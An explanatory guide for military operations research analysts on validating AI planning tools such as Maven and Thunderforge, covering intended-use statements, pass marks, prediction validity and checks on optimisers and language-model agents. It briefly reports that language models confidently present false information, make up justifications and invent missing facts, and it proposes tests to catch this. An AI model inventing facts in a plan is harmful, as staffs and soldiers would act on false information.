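# Validating artificial intelligence for operational-level military planning: a guide for operations research analysts

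## Operational-level planning, the AI tools used in it, and the analyst's job

Operational-level planning turns a government's aims in a war into a campaign. Headquarters staffs work out which battles to fight and in what order, which forces to commit, and how to keep them supplied. They do this with maps, spreadsheets and meetings, and in the past few years they have begun using artificial intelligence (AI) software to gather information, propose options and draft plans. Commanders often ask an operations research analyst (called an operational analyst in Britain) how far to trust this software. These analysts use data, models and experiments to inform military decisions.

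### The operational level

In most Western armed forces, the operational level of command connects the military-strategic level above it with the tactical level below, and translates strategic objectives into tactical actions (Hochfellner, 2026, *Operational Art In The Digital Age*). One example of an operational-level decision is whether, in a South China Sea conflict, the navy should devote warships to escorting the merchant vessels that carry supplies (Alderson, 2026, *The Future of Operations Analysis in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to military analysts).

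A government makes the strategic decision whether to fight for those sea lanes, and a destroyer's crew makes the tactical decisions about how to hunt a submarine. At the operational level, between these two, a commander with a fixed number of destroyers has to decide how many to take away from other tasks, and for how long. The right number, which nobody can look up even after the war, depends on how many days of supplies the forces ashore hold, how many merchant ships the enemy could sink, and what the enemy's submarines would do once escorts appeared.

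### From mission to orders

A staff reaches such a decision by following a set routine. The US Army's version, the military decision-making process, has seven formal steps, but most of the work falls into four categories.

The staff starts with mission analysis. It works out what the higher headquarters wants, which tasks follow from that, what forces and time the staff has to work with, and what it must assume because it cannot find out. For the convoys, it might establish that the troops ashore have supplies for 30 days and assume that the ports will stay open.

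Next the staff develops courses of action, which are fundamentally different candidate plans for achieving the mission. For example, one plan might gather the merchant ships into escorted convoys, while another might send them singly along scattered routes and use the warships to hunt submarines closer to the enemy's bases.

Officers compare the courses by playing each one against the enemy's likely replies in a wargame, an exercise in which people make the decisions of the opposing sides. They then score the courses on criteria such as ships lost or warships left over for other tasks, and the commander picks a course. The criteria deserve some suspicion. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* recalls the "body count" by which US defence secretary Robert McNamara measured progress in Vietnam, and argues that no purely mathematical model captures the friction of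 war.

Planners write the orders last, turning the chosen course of action into instructions that units can carry out. This work is laborious. For air operations, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a 72-hour cycle in which planners match weapons to targets, then aircraft to weapons, then crews, tankers and escorts to aircraft, and finally write an order that specifies every call sign, radio frequency and refuelling point. Staffs have done most of the work on target lists in Excel and PowerPoint, where copies become inconsistent. An officer with an old copy may send aircraft against a target that someone has since moved to the no-strike list.

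### Decision support systems and their spread

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to help people with this kind of work while leaving the decision to them. The literature has no single clear definition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, define it by six functions, all of which a system must perform.

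| Function | What the software does | Example in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in reports, imagery, orders and logistics data and connects them in one knowledge base | Stock reports from artillery units |
| Generate | Produces information and suggestions that fit one user's role | A list of units likely to run short of ammunition, with ways to resupply them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A logistics planner's own dashboard |
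| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Draft orders that amend an earlier order |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the parts of the knowledge base they may see | A plan without the details that allies may not read |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Fire orders that go straight to the artillery's own control system |

By this definition, a chatbot that writes a plan from a typed request is not a decision support system, though it may be part of one. The analyst also has to look beyond the generate function, which produces the advice, because bad data at the ingest function can spoil that advice. For example, US Army units report their ammunition in a form called the LOGSTAT, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say has a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

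The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military and which became known for its use in finding and striking targets. By early 2026, every combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run American operations, had licences. A senior Pentagon official said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

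Maven's use in campaign planning is newer than its use in targeting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is adding force readiness, supply chains, budgets and simulation. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was very good at tactical uses but not yet good at combining supply data for a fight of 90 or 180 days. Much of commands' experience with Maven therefore comes from targeting, and an analyst should be slow to treat it as evidence about planning.

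NATO bought its own version on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a notice from its communications agency, NCIA. NATO (2026) announced that the system reached full technical operational capability in June 2026, and a NATO admiral told Janes that all the alliance's operational headquarters would receive it. About 550 people used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

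Another American project, Thunderforge, is aimed directly at planning. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced it in March 2025 for the Indo-Pacific and European commands, and it combines language models, simulations and automated wargaming, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reports that the Indo-Pacific command tried parts of it in a tabletop exercise that June. The main contractor, Scale AI, now advertises a 36 percent saving in planning time in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*.

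### What is inside one system

The headquarters of a hypothetical corps, a land formation of several divisions, has a tool with two modules. The supply module forecasts how much artillery ammunition each battalion will need and schedules the trucks that deliver it. The planning module reads orders and intelligence reports, drafts courses of action and compares them. The staff see a single tool on one screen, but it contains five kinds of software that fail in different ways.

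The ammunition forecast comes from a predictive model, which estimates an unknown quantity from patterns in past data. Its accuracy depends on how closely the past data resemble the present case. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the classic example of failure, an image classifier trained on winter or European scenes that must then find tanks in a desert. Such a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong label, so a high confidence score is weak evidence that the label is right.

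The truck schedule comes from an optimiser. Someone writes down the choices open to the corps (how many truckloads go from each depot to each battalion), the quantity to minimise (total hours on the road), and the limits on every schedule (no depot ships more than it holds, and every battalion receives at least its forecast need). The software then searches for the best schedule within those limits. According to Alderson, an optimiser can certify that no better solution exists, reports when there is no solution at all, and returns the same answer each time.

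All of that applies only to the problem as someone wrote it down. If the enemy destroyed a bridge last night and the route map still shows it, the schedule is optimal for a road network that no longer exists. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco liken allocating aircraft to targets to the parcel scheduling that FedEx, UPS and Amazon do every day, and suggest that the military task might take a few hours, including human review, instead of 12 to 18. The comparison is fair for the search itself but weaker for the inputs, because parcel companies do not operate under enemy attack.

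The planning module compares courses of action using a combat simulation, a computer model that plays out a battle or campaign under stated assumptions. It might run each course 500 times with different random draws and report the percentage of runs in which the corps reaches a river on time. That percentage depends on everything the programmers assumed, including what they allowed the enemy to do.

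The drafts come from a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers, plans or code in response to instructions. It offers no certificate, and Alderson warns that repeating a request is likely to produce different answers. People disagree about how much to ask of it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco limit language models to narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of documents that partner nations may see, and leave experienced people to match weapons to targets. The military wants much more from Thunderforge. According to DefenseScoop, it wants draft operations plans, automated wargaming, and a comparison of the advantages and risks of each course of action.

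An agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools. It chooses its own next step, such as querying a database, running the simulation, or revising the draft based on the result. Alderson objects that a language model cannot tell a feasible plan from an impossible one and will produce something plausible either way. This objection is strongest against a model working without tools. An agent can write the supply problem as a set of constraints, pass it to an optimiser, and get back a certificate of whether it is feasible. The analyst then has to check whether the agent wrote the right constraints.

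### Why "the AI" is never one thing to validate

Alderson calls it a reification fallacy to treat AI as a single thing and assume that it has all the strengths of its parts, or all their weaknesses. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. Praise does not always apply either, so a month of accurate ammunition forecasts is no evidence that the language model drafts good courses of action.

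Testing the parts one at a time is also not enough, because one part's output is often another's input. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, a set of slides by Gustave, the chief data officer of NATO's military headquarters, describes software that extracts people, places and equipment from raw intelligence reports and builds a picture of the enemy's forces for use in wargames and simulations. If that software misses an artillery brigade, even a flawless simulation will return a false result. If five components in a chain are each right 95 percent of the time and fail independently, all five are right only about 77 percent of the time (0.95^5). Real components do not fail independently, which is a reason to test the whole chain instead of multiplying the individual rates.

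An analyst also can't tell from a product's name exactly what it contains. When CSIS, a Washington research institute, published its explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Anthropic's model Claude had been supplying the language functions of the American Maven, but the government had already ordered Claude's removal. NATO's version runs models from Mistral and Meta. CSIS also describes a component called Maven Logic, which lets people build and release new functions without writing code, so the list of things to test can grow between exercises. "Does Maven work?" is therefore too loose a question to answer, but an analyst can investigate whether one version of one module works for particular people facing a particular decision.

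### The analyst's work

Alderson, who chairs the operations research department at the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides the work of operations analysts by what they deliver. A study answers one question once, such as his convoy question, by mixing calculation with qualitative judgement, and ends in a report and a briefing for a senior decision-maker. A decision support tool is a standalone program that an analyst uses repeatedly on a specialised problem, such as scheduling training sessions at a flight school. This category is narrower than CSET's "system", which serves a whole headquarters. Automated analytics run inside a larger production system, where front-line staff use them in bulk, for instance to feed daily satellite images into assessments of readiness.

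The corps's planning module does not fit the scheme well. It answers questions that once required a study, but any staff officer can log in and get those answers, as with automated analytics. In a study, the analyst who chose the assumptions could defend them to the commander. No one can defend the assumptions behind the module's drafts unless someone has examined them beforehand, and examining them is the new part of the analyst's job.

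Alderson passes on a still-useful rule from Wayne Hughes, a retired navy captain and analyst: spend a third of the time defining the problem, a third on the analysis and a third on the report. He also shows how a tool changes its users' work. Before the flight school had its scheduler, people struggled to find any workable timetable by hand; afterwards they spent their time on what-if questions. He therefore wants evaluators to measure the joint performance of user and tool, and calls it misguided to evaluate the tool alone.

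### Verification, validation and accreditation

Alderson lists verification and validation for AI-enabled workflows among the things the field still lacks. Verification checks whether the tool matches its specification. Validation checks whether the tool is accurate or useful enough for a stated purpose. Accreditation is an authority's formal decision that people may use the tool for that purpose.

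The corps's supply module can pass verification and fail validation. Its specification is to estimate the rounds each gun fires per day from the records of the past five years' exercises, then multiply by the number of guns and days. In this invented example, the records give 100 rounds per gun per day, so for three battalions of 18 guns over 72 hours, the module returns 3 × 18 × 100 × 3 = 16,200 rounds. The analyst works through 200 such cases independently and the module matches every one, which verifies that the builders made what the specification describes.

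Then the analyst compares the forecast with the latest exercise, in which the same battalions fired 24,300 rounds, 50 percent more than forecast. The corps had since adopted faster targeting software, and its guns engaged more targets each day than in the older records. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect this pressure on ammunition wherever systems like Maven speed up the artillery. A corps that had stocked only the forecast amount would have run out of shells after two days. The same module might still be valid for planning exercises with the older equipment.

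The analyst reports such findings, and someone with authority decides whether to accredit the tool for a particular use. The corps's chief of staff, for example, might accredit the module for exercises of the older kind and forbid it for operations. Security accreditation is different because it only permits software to run on a network. NATO's Security Accreditation Board gave the alliance's Maven this permission for its classified network. NATO also reports that its communications agency confirmed by letter that the system met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, the command that uses it, which is closer to verification. Validation must still determine whether a given forecast or plan is good enough for a given decision, and an analyst can begin that work only when someone has written down what the decision is.

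## Deciding what the tool is for and what would count as good enough

An intended-use statement sets out who will use a tool, for which decision and under what conditions. Analysts write it with the staff before they test anything, because a forecast that is good enough for an exercise may be useless in a war. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, gives the general rule for simulation models that the modeller must specify the purpose, context and performance criteria before validation can start.

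Staffs may be tempted to skip this step with AI tools because a language model will attempt almost any request. In another report on decision support systems, CSET warns that flexible tools without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse.

### What goes into the statement

The analyst first establishes who will use the tool and how experienced they are. An officer who has planned resupply for ten years will notice that a truck schedule depends on a ferry that stops at night, but someone who joined the headquarters last month probably won't.

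Next, the analyst defines the decision the tool will support, in enough detail that two people would agree on whether a given request falls under it. For example, "improve logistics" is too vague, but "choose which trucks take artillery ammunition to which battalion over the next 72 hours" is specific enough.

The conditions cover the region, the equipment, the data feeds and the software version. If a statement for the supply module had listed the old targeting software as a condition, the staff would have known before the latest exercise that they had no evidence for the new software.

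To assess the consequence of error, the analyst asks what happens if the tool is wrong, how soon someone would notice, and whether there would still be time to fix it. Errors in opposite directions often have very different consequences. Sending a battalion too few shells leaves its guns unable to fire, which is usually worse than wasting truck journeys by sending too many.

The last entry, what the staff would do without the tool, is easy to forget. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe ammunition planners who coordinate by voice, email and chat and keep much of the information in spreadsheets. A tool that makes mistakes may still be worth having if it makes fewer than this process does.

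The statements for the two modules of the invented corps tool might look like this:

| Entry | Supply module | Planning module |
|---|---|---|
| User | Logistics officers who have also planned resupply by hand | Trained planners working as a team |
| Decision | Which trucks take how much artillery ammunition to which battalion in the next 72 hours | Which courses of action the staff develops and shows to the commander |
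| Conditions | Current guns and targeting software; stock reports less than 12 hours old; a route map updated that day | Land operations in one named region; only documents that the staff has loaded; at least 24 hours to plan |
| Consequence of error | Guns run out of shells, or trucks make useless journeys on dangerous roads | The staff misses a better plan, wastes hours on an impossible one, or sends a brigade into a trap |
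| Without the tool | Spreadsheets, telephone calls and a schedule that takes six hours | Three courses of action, which planners draft by hand in 12 hours |

### From a statement to a pass mark

Weil (1983) argues in *What is an Adequate Model?* that whether a model is good enough depends on what it is used for. An analyst can set a numerical standard for that use by considering the consequences of error and how well the existing method performs.

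Suppose the supply module forecasts that a battalion will need 5,400 rounds over 72 hours (18 guns × 100 rounds a day × 3 days), and the trucks deliver exactly that. The battalion also keeps 1,350 rounds in reserve, so it can fire 6,750 rounds, 25 percent more than the forecast, before it runs out. If it needs 20 percent more than the forecast, the reserve covers the difference. But at the rate each battalion fired in the latest exercise, 2,700 rounds a day, it would run out after 60 hours.

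The corps's records show that when the staff forecast by hand, a battalion runs out in 10 percent of these 72-hour periods. With three battalions, that is about one shortage every ten days. The chief of staff decides that the module must halve the rate to 5 percent, or one shortage every 20 days. The chief of staff should make this choice because it weighs the danger to soldiers against the cost of a new tool. The analyst helps by converting the percentages into days between shortages, which a commander can picture more easily.

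As a second limit, the analyst requires that the trucks spend no more hours on the road than they do under the staff's own schedules. Without it, the module could pass by sending every battalion twice what it needs.

### Why the planning module has no ground truth

Ground truth is a known correct answer that an analyst can score an output against. The supply module's forecast has ground truth after three days, when the battalions count the shells they have fired, but the planning module's drafts never have it.

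Suppose the module drafts one plan to cross a river in the north and another to cross it in the south. The commander chooses the south, and the corps gets across with heavy losses. Nobody will ever know how the northern crossing would have gone. Even the southern result doesn't show clearly whether that plan was good, because enemy mistakes and the weather also affect the outcome.

The plan that experienced officers would have written is a poor answer key, because two good staffs can reach different plans from the same orders. Scoring against it would also penalize the tool for good ideas the officers had missed, which are the ideas the staff most wants from it. A combat simulation can score both the officers' plan and the tool's, but its assumptions need separate testing.

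### The case for utility over accuracy

*A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, argues from this difficulty that when people and AI agents plan together at the operational level, they should aim for utility rather than accuracy. The researchers were part of Machine Speed Command and Control, a British project that studied how such planning could work. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran it from 2021 to 2024.

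They reason that complex problems have no correct or incorrect formulations. Plans are only better or worse, and people can tell which only in retrospect. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of most planning, and it would be unreasonable to demand it from AI that supports planning. They would rather ask whether the software gives planners plausible insights and helps them produce sound, compelling plans. The software is useful if it makes people think harder and their plans improve.

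The team thought of 65 ways to change operational planning, picked eight to develop, and reported trials of two with working software in early 2024. Both trials used the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily, and the same two former operational planners took part in each.

In January, the planners tried a tool called the Stakeholder Mapper. They named an issue, such as a possible Allied move, and after 10 to 15 minutes the tool showed them who had an interest in it and what each party wanted. It used Falcon 40B, a language model far less capable than current ones, with a small collection of documents about the invasion and a transcript of an earlier planning session. The planners saw parties they had not considered and discussed at length how these might react.

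In March, they tried a tool that proposed "decisive conditions", events or circumstances that would give a commander a marked advantage. In Sicily, one might have been Allied control of the air over the beaches. The planners found some proposals new and useful but doubted the quality and relevance of others. Some belonged at the tactical level. Others seemed to them too deductive, because the software had worked backwards from the campaign's goal. The team had meant it to start from the crux of the operational problem and the vulnerabilities identified there, but had too little data on those vulnerabilities. The planners spent extra time working out where the odd proposals came from, which offset some of the effort the tool had saved.

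Turner and colleagues conclude that the planners and the software were more effective together than either would have been alone. The evidence is thin, and they acknowledge most of the reasons. They expected a low level of evidence from a first trial, and they collected it by watching the planners and talking with them afterwards. The trial had no time pressure and no real headquarters. Team members also passed requests between the planners and the tool, because the part of the software meant to do this was unfinished.

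The two planners were also members of the research team. They had led a week of planning on the same invasion and had produced some of the data the software used, so they could easily separate good suggestions from bad. The trials had no control group. They show that a language model could give two experts some useful prompts, but they did not measure whether the final plans were better. Because the model was old, its weak proposals are not good evidence about current models. The researchers recommend testing a new scenario with participants who have never seen it, and looking for ways the tools make planning worse.

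### Where accuracy still matters

The argument for utility holds for the choice between a northern and a southern crossing, but not for everything written in the plan.

Suppose the planning module generates a plan for a brigade to drive 180 kilometres along one road during ten hours of darkness and attack at dawn. The brigade has 900 vehicles, which travel at 20 kilometres an hour and keep 100 metres apart. The first vehicle arrives after nine hours (180 ÷ 20). But the column is 90 kilometres long, so the last vehicle arrives four and a half hours later, well into daylight. The brigade can't carry out this plan, even if a planner finds the idea original and stimulating.

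Plans also contain facts, such as where each unit is, how much weight a bridge can bear, and what the higher headquarters has ordered. These have correct answers, which someone in the headquarters can usually look up. The analyst can therefore go through a draft line by line, judging the facts and calculations by their accuracy and the choices that rest on them by their utility.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the standard for AI should perhaps be lower in operational planning than in riskier fields where inaccuracy is critical. That is hard to accept for a corps, which may commit tens of thousands of soldiers based on one plan. "Compelling" is also a dangerous standard for a language model, because a compelling plan that gets a bridge wrong is worse than a dull one, and CSET warns that these models can present false information confidently and make up justifications for it.

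A tool that only makes suggestions can be less accurate if planners can recognise and discard the bad ones. In the slides for their study, Turner, Roberts and colleagues (2024) credit part of the tools' value to the novelty of their output rather than its accuracy, with the qualification "when used by expert planners". That qualification belongs in the user entry of the intended-use statement. The experts in the study knew Sicily extremely well. A staff new to a region is much less likely to spot a false suggestion, so it needs a more accurate tool.

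### When an analyst can validate a prediction

Some of what the two modules produce is neither a fact nor a choice. "This battalion will need 5,400 rounds" and "the southern crossing succeeds in 70 percent of runs" are predictions. James Hodges and James Dewar, in *Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (1992), a report for the research institute RAND, gave four conditions that a situation must meet before anyone can validate a model's predictions about it:

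1. People can observe and measure the situation.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. It also stays constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary.
4. People can collect ample data for testing the predictions.

The conditions apply to what the model describes, so better software alone can't satisfy them. The corps tool makes at least three kinds of prediction, which differ greatly in how well they meet the conditions.

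| Condition | Truck journey times in exercises | Ammunition needs in a war | Success of a course of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Yes, from vehicle trackers | Mostly, though stock reports have gaps | Only for the course the commander chose |
| Constant over time | Yes, until the trucks or roads change | No, because new software and tactics change the rate of fire | No, because the enemy adapts |
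| Constant when omitted conditions vary | Mostly, if the model includes weather and traffic | Doubtful, because the module leaves out the enemy's behaviour | No, because morale, surprise and politics all matter |
| Ample data | Yes, thousands of journeys | No, few wars with similar forces | No, one attempt in each operation |

An analyst can validate the journey times by comparing predictions with records. The wartime forecast fails at least two of the conditions, so success in exercises supports it only weakly. *Sources of Unresolvable Uncertainties in Weakly Predictive Distributed Virtual Environments* (Millar, Blake and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "weakly predictive" for models that describe some elements of a real system but carry a lot of uncertainty, and it cautions analysts against overstating how well such models predict. For the supply module, this means a larger reserve of shells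 in war than the exercise records would justify.

The planning module's success rates fail all or nearly all of the four conditions. CSET similarly distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which there are no accurate models. Running a simulation another 500 times can't remove a staff's uncertainty about what the enemy will do.

### What a model that fails can still do

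In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, published the year before his report with Dewar, Hodges (1991) calls a model "bad" if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if nobody has the data to support or refute it. He thought most combat models were bad by this definition. He found six legitimate uses for bad models: keeping track of data, running part of an automatic system, arguing from a favourable case, helping people think, selling an idea, and training people to behave in a particular way. Each use needs its own kind of evaluation, and four are relevant to the corps tool.

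If the software is used to keep track of data, the analyst only has to check that it reads the right numbers and summarises them correctly. The planning module might compile 40 reports into a list of every unit's position and supplies, and that list could be useful even if the staff ignored all the module's plans.

The supply module is a case of using a model inside an automatic system. Hodges describes another, DRIVE, a RAND program that scheduled repairs of aircraft parts for the US Air Force. Decades of data contradicted its model of how parts fail, yet early results from a prototype at one depot suggested that it scheduled repairs as well as claimed. Such a system should be judged by how well it performs as a whole. Hodges adds that nobody should test it by assuming its own model is true, because that is the easiest possible test. An analyst should therefore check the module's truck schedules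 against the demand that battalions actually had, rather than against the module's own demand forecasts.

A staff can use a simulation that it doesn't believe by arguing from a favourable case. Suppose the simulation leaves out breakdowns and enemy drones, and under one course of action the corps still reaches the river too late. The real corps would do worse, so the staff can reject that course. It can't accept another course merely because the simulated corps arrives on time. The argument fails if the simulation also leaves out something that would help the corps, such as allied engineers who could build a second bridge.

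The main use of the planning module's drafts is to help people think. Hodges insists that a bad model can only give people ideas, and that they must use other means to find out whether those ideas are true. He proposes measuring the number of good ideas produced for a given amount of resources. In his example, a research team prints briefing charts with blanks where a combat model's results would go, and his 15-year-old nephew fills in numbers. The team throws away every set of charts that it can't explain plausibly. The remaining charts have the same logical standing as the model's output and cost far less to produce.

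The corps could compare the planning module with two extra officers for a day, or with a general-purpose chatbot given the same documents. The module should give the staff more good ideas than these alternatives would for the same money and time. Hodges notes that a decision aid can leave its users worse off if it slows them down or misdirects them.

In *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, Bigelow and Davis (2003) recommend qualifying the verdict in uncertain cases, with a label such as "valid for exploratory analysis". The label is useful only if it changes what the staff does. For the planning module, it could mean that planners may use the simulation to find out which assumptions matter, but may not present a success rate to the commander as a forecast.

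### Which measure to trust

An analyst can judge a tool by the effort it saves, the quality of its outputs, the quality of the decisions people make with it, or the outcome in the field. Each of these is closer to what the commander cares about than the one before it, and generally harder to measure. The hours a staff spends on a plan are easy to count, but people may dispute for decades whether the plan helped to win a campaign.

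A good result on an easier measure doesn't guarantee one on a harder measure. The planning module might save the staff eight hours and produce three drafts without a factual error. But if the force crosses the river in the south in all three, and tired planners stop looking for alternatives, the commander may end up with a worse choice than before.

One measure of effort is the number of people needed to do a task. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System in 2022 for targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war in 2003. They think gains of this size are also possible in ammunition resupply and air planning.

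Even if the figure is exactly right, it only counts staff. It doesn't measure the rate of wrong targets in either year or what the strikes achieved. The two teams also worked nineteen years apart, so other changes in technology and methods may account for part of the difference.

The smaller team may also have done less checking. If both teams handled the same number of targets in the same time, the smaller one had a hundredth of the labour for each. A target that once received ten person-hours of work would now receive six minutes. The software may do the rest of the work better than people did, or people may have spent some of that time catching mistakes. An analyst would have to compare the two teams' targets to find out.

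The right measure depends on the module. In an exercise, the analyst can easily observe whether the guns run out of ammunition, so the supply module should be judged directly on that outcome. For the planning module, decision quality is usually the highest measure the analyst can obtain. The analyst might set two requirements before any trial begins. Every unit, place and movement in a draft must agree with the staff's own documents and calculations. Experienced planners who don't know which staffs had the module must also rate the plans made with it at least as highly as those made without it. If the module fails either requirement, the eight hours it saves shouldn't count in its favour.

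## Testing the tool's own outputs: data, calculations and language-model errors

A language model's draft can match the staff's documents and still be wrong, because the documents may be wrong. The analyst therefore tests the data first, then the calculations that use them, and the model's drafts last. In any other order, an incorrect stock figure can look like a language-model error, and the analyst may spend a week investigating the wrong component.

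### Missing, stale and unrepresentative data

The analyst starts by listing all the information the decision depends on and finding out who holds it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give an example from air planning in which a target requires four missiles of a type that only specially qualified pilots may fire. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two of the missiles. It can't determine whether the mission is possible because only the squadron keeps records of its pilots' qualifications, so someone has to call and ask.

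The software may fill in missing data without alerting anyone, for instance by treating a blank qualification as a yes. An analyst can test for this by deleting records from a copy of the data. In the invented corps, the analyst removes one battalion's stock report and checks whether the supply module warns the user, as it should. If the module instead treats the battalion's stocks as full, it may send that battalion no trucks.

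Old records need a similar test. The supply module's intended-use statement allows stock reports up to 12 hours old. At the latest exercise's rate of 2,700 rounds a day, a battalion would fire its entire reserve of 1,350 rounds in that time. A report just inside the limit could therefore show a full reserve that the battalion has already fired. The analyst should ask for fresher reports or have the module subtract the likely firing since each report. The analyst should also check the shell count at a few gun positions to see whether the reports were right when the units sent them.

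Records can be complete and up to date but describe the wrong conditions. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, recall that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They advise commanders to ask whether the training data support the system's conclusions, how the data were collected, and how often they are updated.

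Testing the module on the whole of the most recent exercise is harder and fairer than testing it on a random fifth of the past five years' records. With a random fifth, the module will have learned from other days of the same exercises, so it will look better than it is. In the corps, testing on the most recent exercise would have exposed the 50 percent shortfall in the ammunition forecast.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that there are generally no tools yet to detect AI failures automatically. As a crude alarm, the module can still flag any day when the rate of fire or the mix of weapons falls outside the range in its training records.

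### What an optimiser proves

Once the inputs are sound, the analyst checks the truck schedule. Feasibility is the easy part to check, because it only requires comparing the finished schedule with the limits. A short program, written separately from the tool, adds up what each depot ships and what each battalion receives.

Proving that a schedule is good takes more work, because the optimiser has to rule out schedules it never examined. It does this by calculating a bound, a number of hours that no schedule can beat.

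Suppose the three battalions need 16,200 rounds, a truck carries 250, and every round trip takes four hours. The optimiser finds a schedule with 68 trips, or 272 hours on the road. It then solves an easier version of the problem in which trucks may make fractions of a trip. That version needs 64.8 trips (16,200 ÷ 250), or 259.2 hours. Every real schedule is also allowed in the easier version, so none can take less than 259.2 hours. The optimiser's schedule is therefore at most 12.8 hours longer than the best one, a gap of 4.7 percent (12.8 ÷ 272).

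The optimiser can now raise the bound. Each battalion needs 21.6 truckloads (5,400 ÷ 250), which means at least 22 trips. That makes 66 trips in total, or 264 hours. If the optimiser finds a schedule with 66 trips, it has met the bound and can stop searching.

Large problems can take too long to finish, so users often tell the software to stop once the gap falls below a set figure, such as 1 percent. The analyst should record that figure, because some programs call the resulting schedule "optimal". But a 1 percent gap matters far less than a forecast that is 50 percent too low.

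### Alderson's comparison and the agents that run optimisers

Alderson compares optimisation with language models point by point and favours optimisation on every point. He credits only optimisation with certificates, repeatable answers, signals that show what went wrong, systematic what-if analysis, and the ability to find the worst failures an enemy could cause in a plan. He also says that, when no schedule is possible, only optimisation lets the user work out what would make one possible, such as ten more trucks.

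An agent that hands the problem to an optimiser inherits many of these strengths, but with conditions.

| Property | Language model alone | Agent that writes and runs an optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that no better plan exists | None | Yes, for the problem as the agent wrote it |
| Reliable report that no plan is possible | None | Yes, for the problem as the agent wrote it |
| Same answer every time | No | Yes, if the staff reruns the saved program; no, if the agent starts again |
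| Systematic what-if analysis | No | Yes, by changing the inputs to the saved program |
| Warning when something is wrong | None | Yes, if the program crashes; none, if the agent misread a rule |

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of this kind on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects in ten industries. The agents received the client's original files and could question a simulated client, who knew the business but offered no help with the mathematics. A hidden program then checked each solution against the client's actual rules. Each of eleven models tried every task five times. The best, Grok 4.6, satisfied all the rules in 88 percent of attempts, and the weakest did so in 45 percent.

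When the agents satisfied the rules, their solutions were on average 97 to 101 percent as good as the experts' solutions. Each model's average covers only the tasks it got right, which may have been the easier ones. Even so, current agents can often build a working model of a problem, which counts against Alderson's view that language models are fundamentally unable to do so.

Language-model agents are not yet reliable enough for a corps to use their schedules unchecked. Wang and colleagues calculate that about 86 percent of the best agent's shortfall against the experts came from solutions that broke the rules, and the rest from solutions that followed them but were mediocre. The same agent could also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Military tasks may be harder, because the simulated client in these tests always had the facts and no enemy was attacking the trucks.

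### Checking the translation into mathematics

The weak point is the step from words to equations. In the corps, every battalion must receive its forecast need of 5,400 rounds. If an agent instead writes that the three battalions together must receive 16,200, the program still runs without an error. When one battalion is much closer to the depot than the others, the optimiser correctly proves that the best schedule sends it all 16,200 rounds and the other two battalions none.

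Silent errors like this were common a year ago. In *ORGEval* (2025), the two best models each got about 55 percent of their formulations right. Only about 2 percent of their programs failed to compile, so roughly 43 percent compiled but were wrong.

Letting a model run and revise its program helps. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, tested this with eleven small open models on 2,634 problems. One model's accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent, but none exceeded about 73 percent. Running a program exposes a crash or an absurd total, but it may not reveal that the model left out a rule.

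Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer keys. *OptiMind* (2025) reviewed three widely used test sets, all among the nine that Luo and colleagues used, and found that 41 to 51 percent of the items needed correction or clarification. After the corrections, one model's accuracy rose from 40–60 percent to 70–90 percent. An analyst who borrows a test set should solve a sample of it by hand before attributing errors to the tool.

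Using a second model to check the first is inexpensive, but the check can miss errors. *VeriSimpl* (2026) describes a method in which a language model's reasoning has to agree with the solver's results. The method occasionally approved wrong answers, mainly because the checker had misread the problem in the same way as the program's author. It also could not detect a requirement that the program left out altogether.

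*Opt-Verifier* (2026) translates the solution back into plain language so that a checker can look for logical errors. The researchers used a second language model as the checker, but a headquarters can use a logistics officer. Anyone who has planned a resupply would question a solution that reads "All 16,200 rounds go to the 1st Battalion."

The analyst can add two tests that need no AI. The first is to match every rule in the order to a line of the program. The second is to give the program one schedule that the staff knows is legal and several that each break one rule, and check that it accepts only the legal one.

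### Invented facts and missing ones

Language models sometimes answer questions when they lack the necessary information. To test for this, the analyst asks the planning module questions whose answers aren't in the loaded documents, such as the weight limit of a bridge that appears in none of them. The module should respond that the information is missing. The analyst also samples ordinary drafts and traces every unit, place, number and date to its source.

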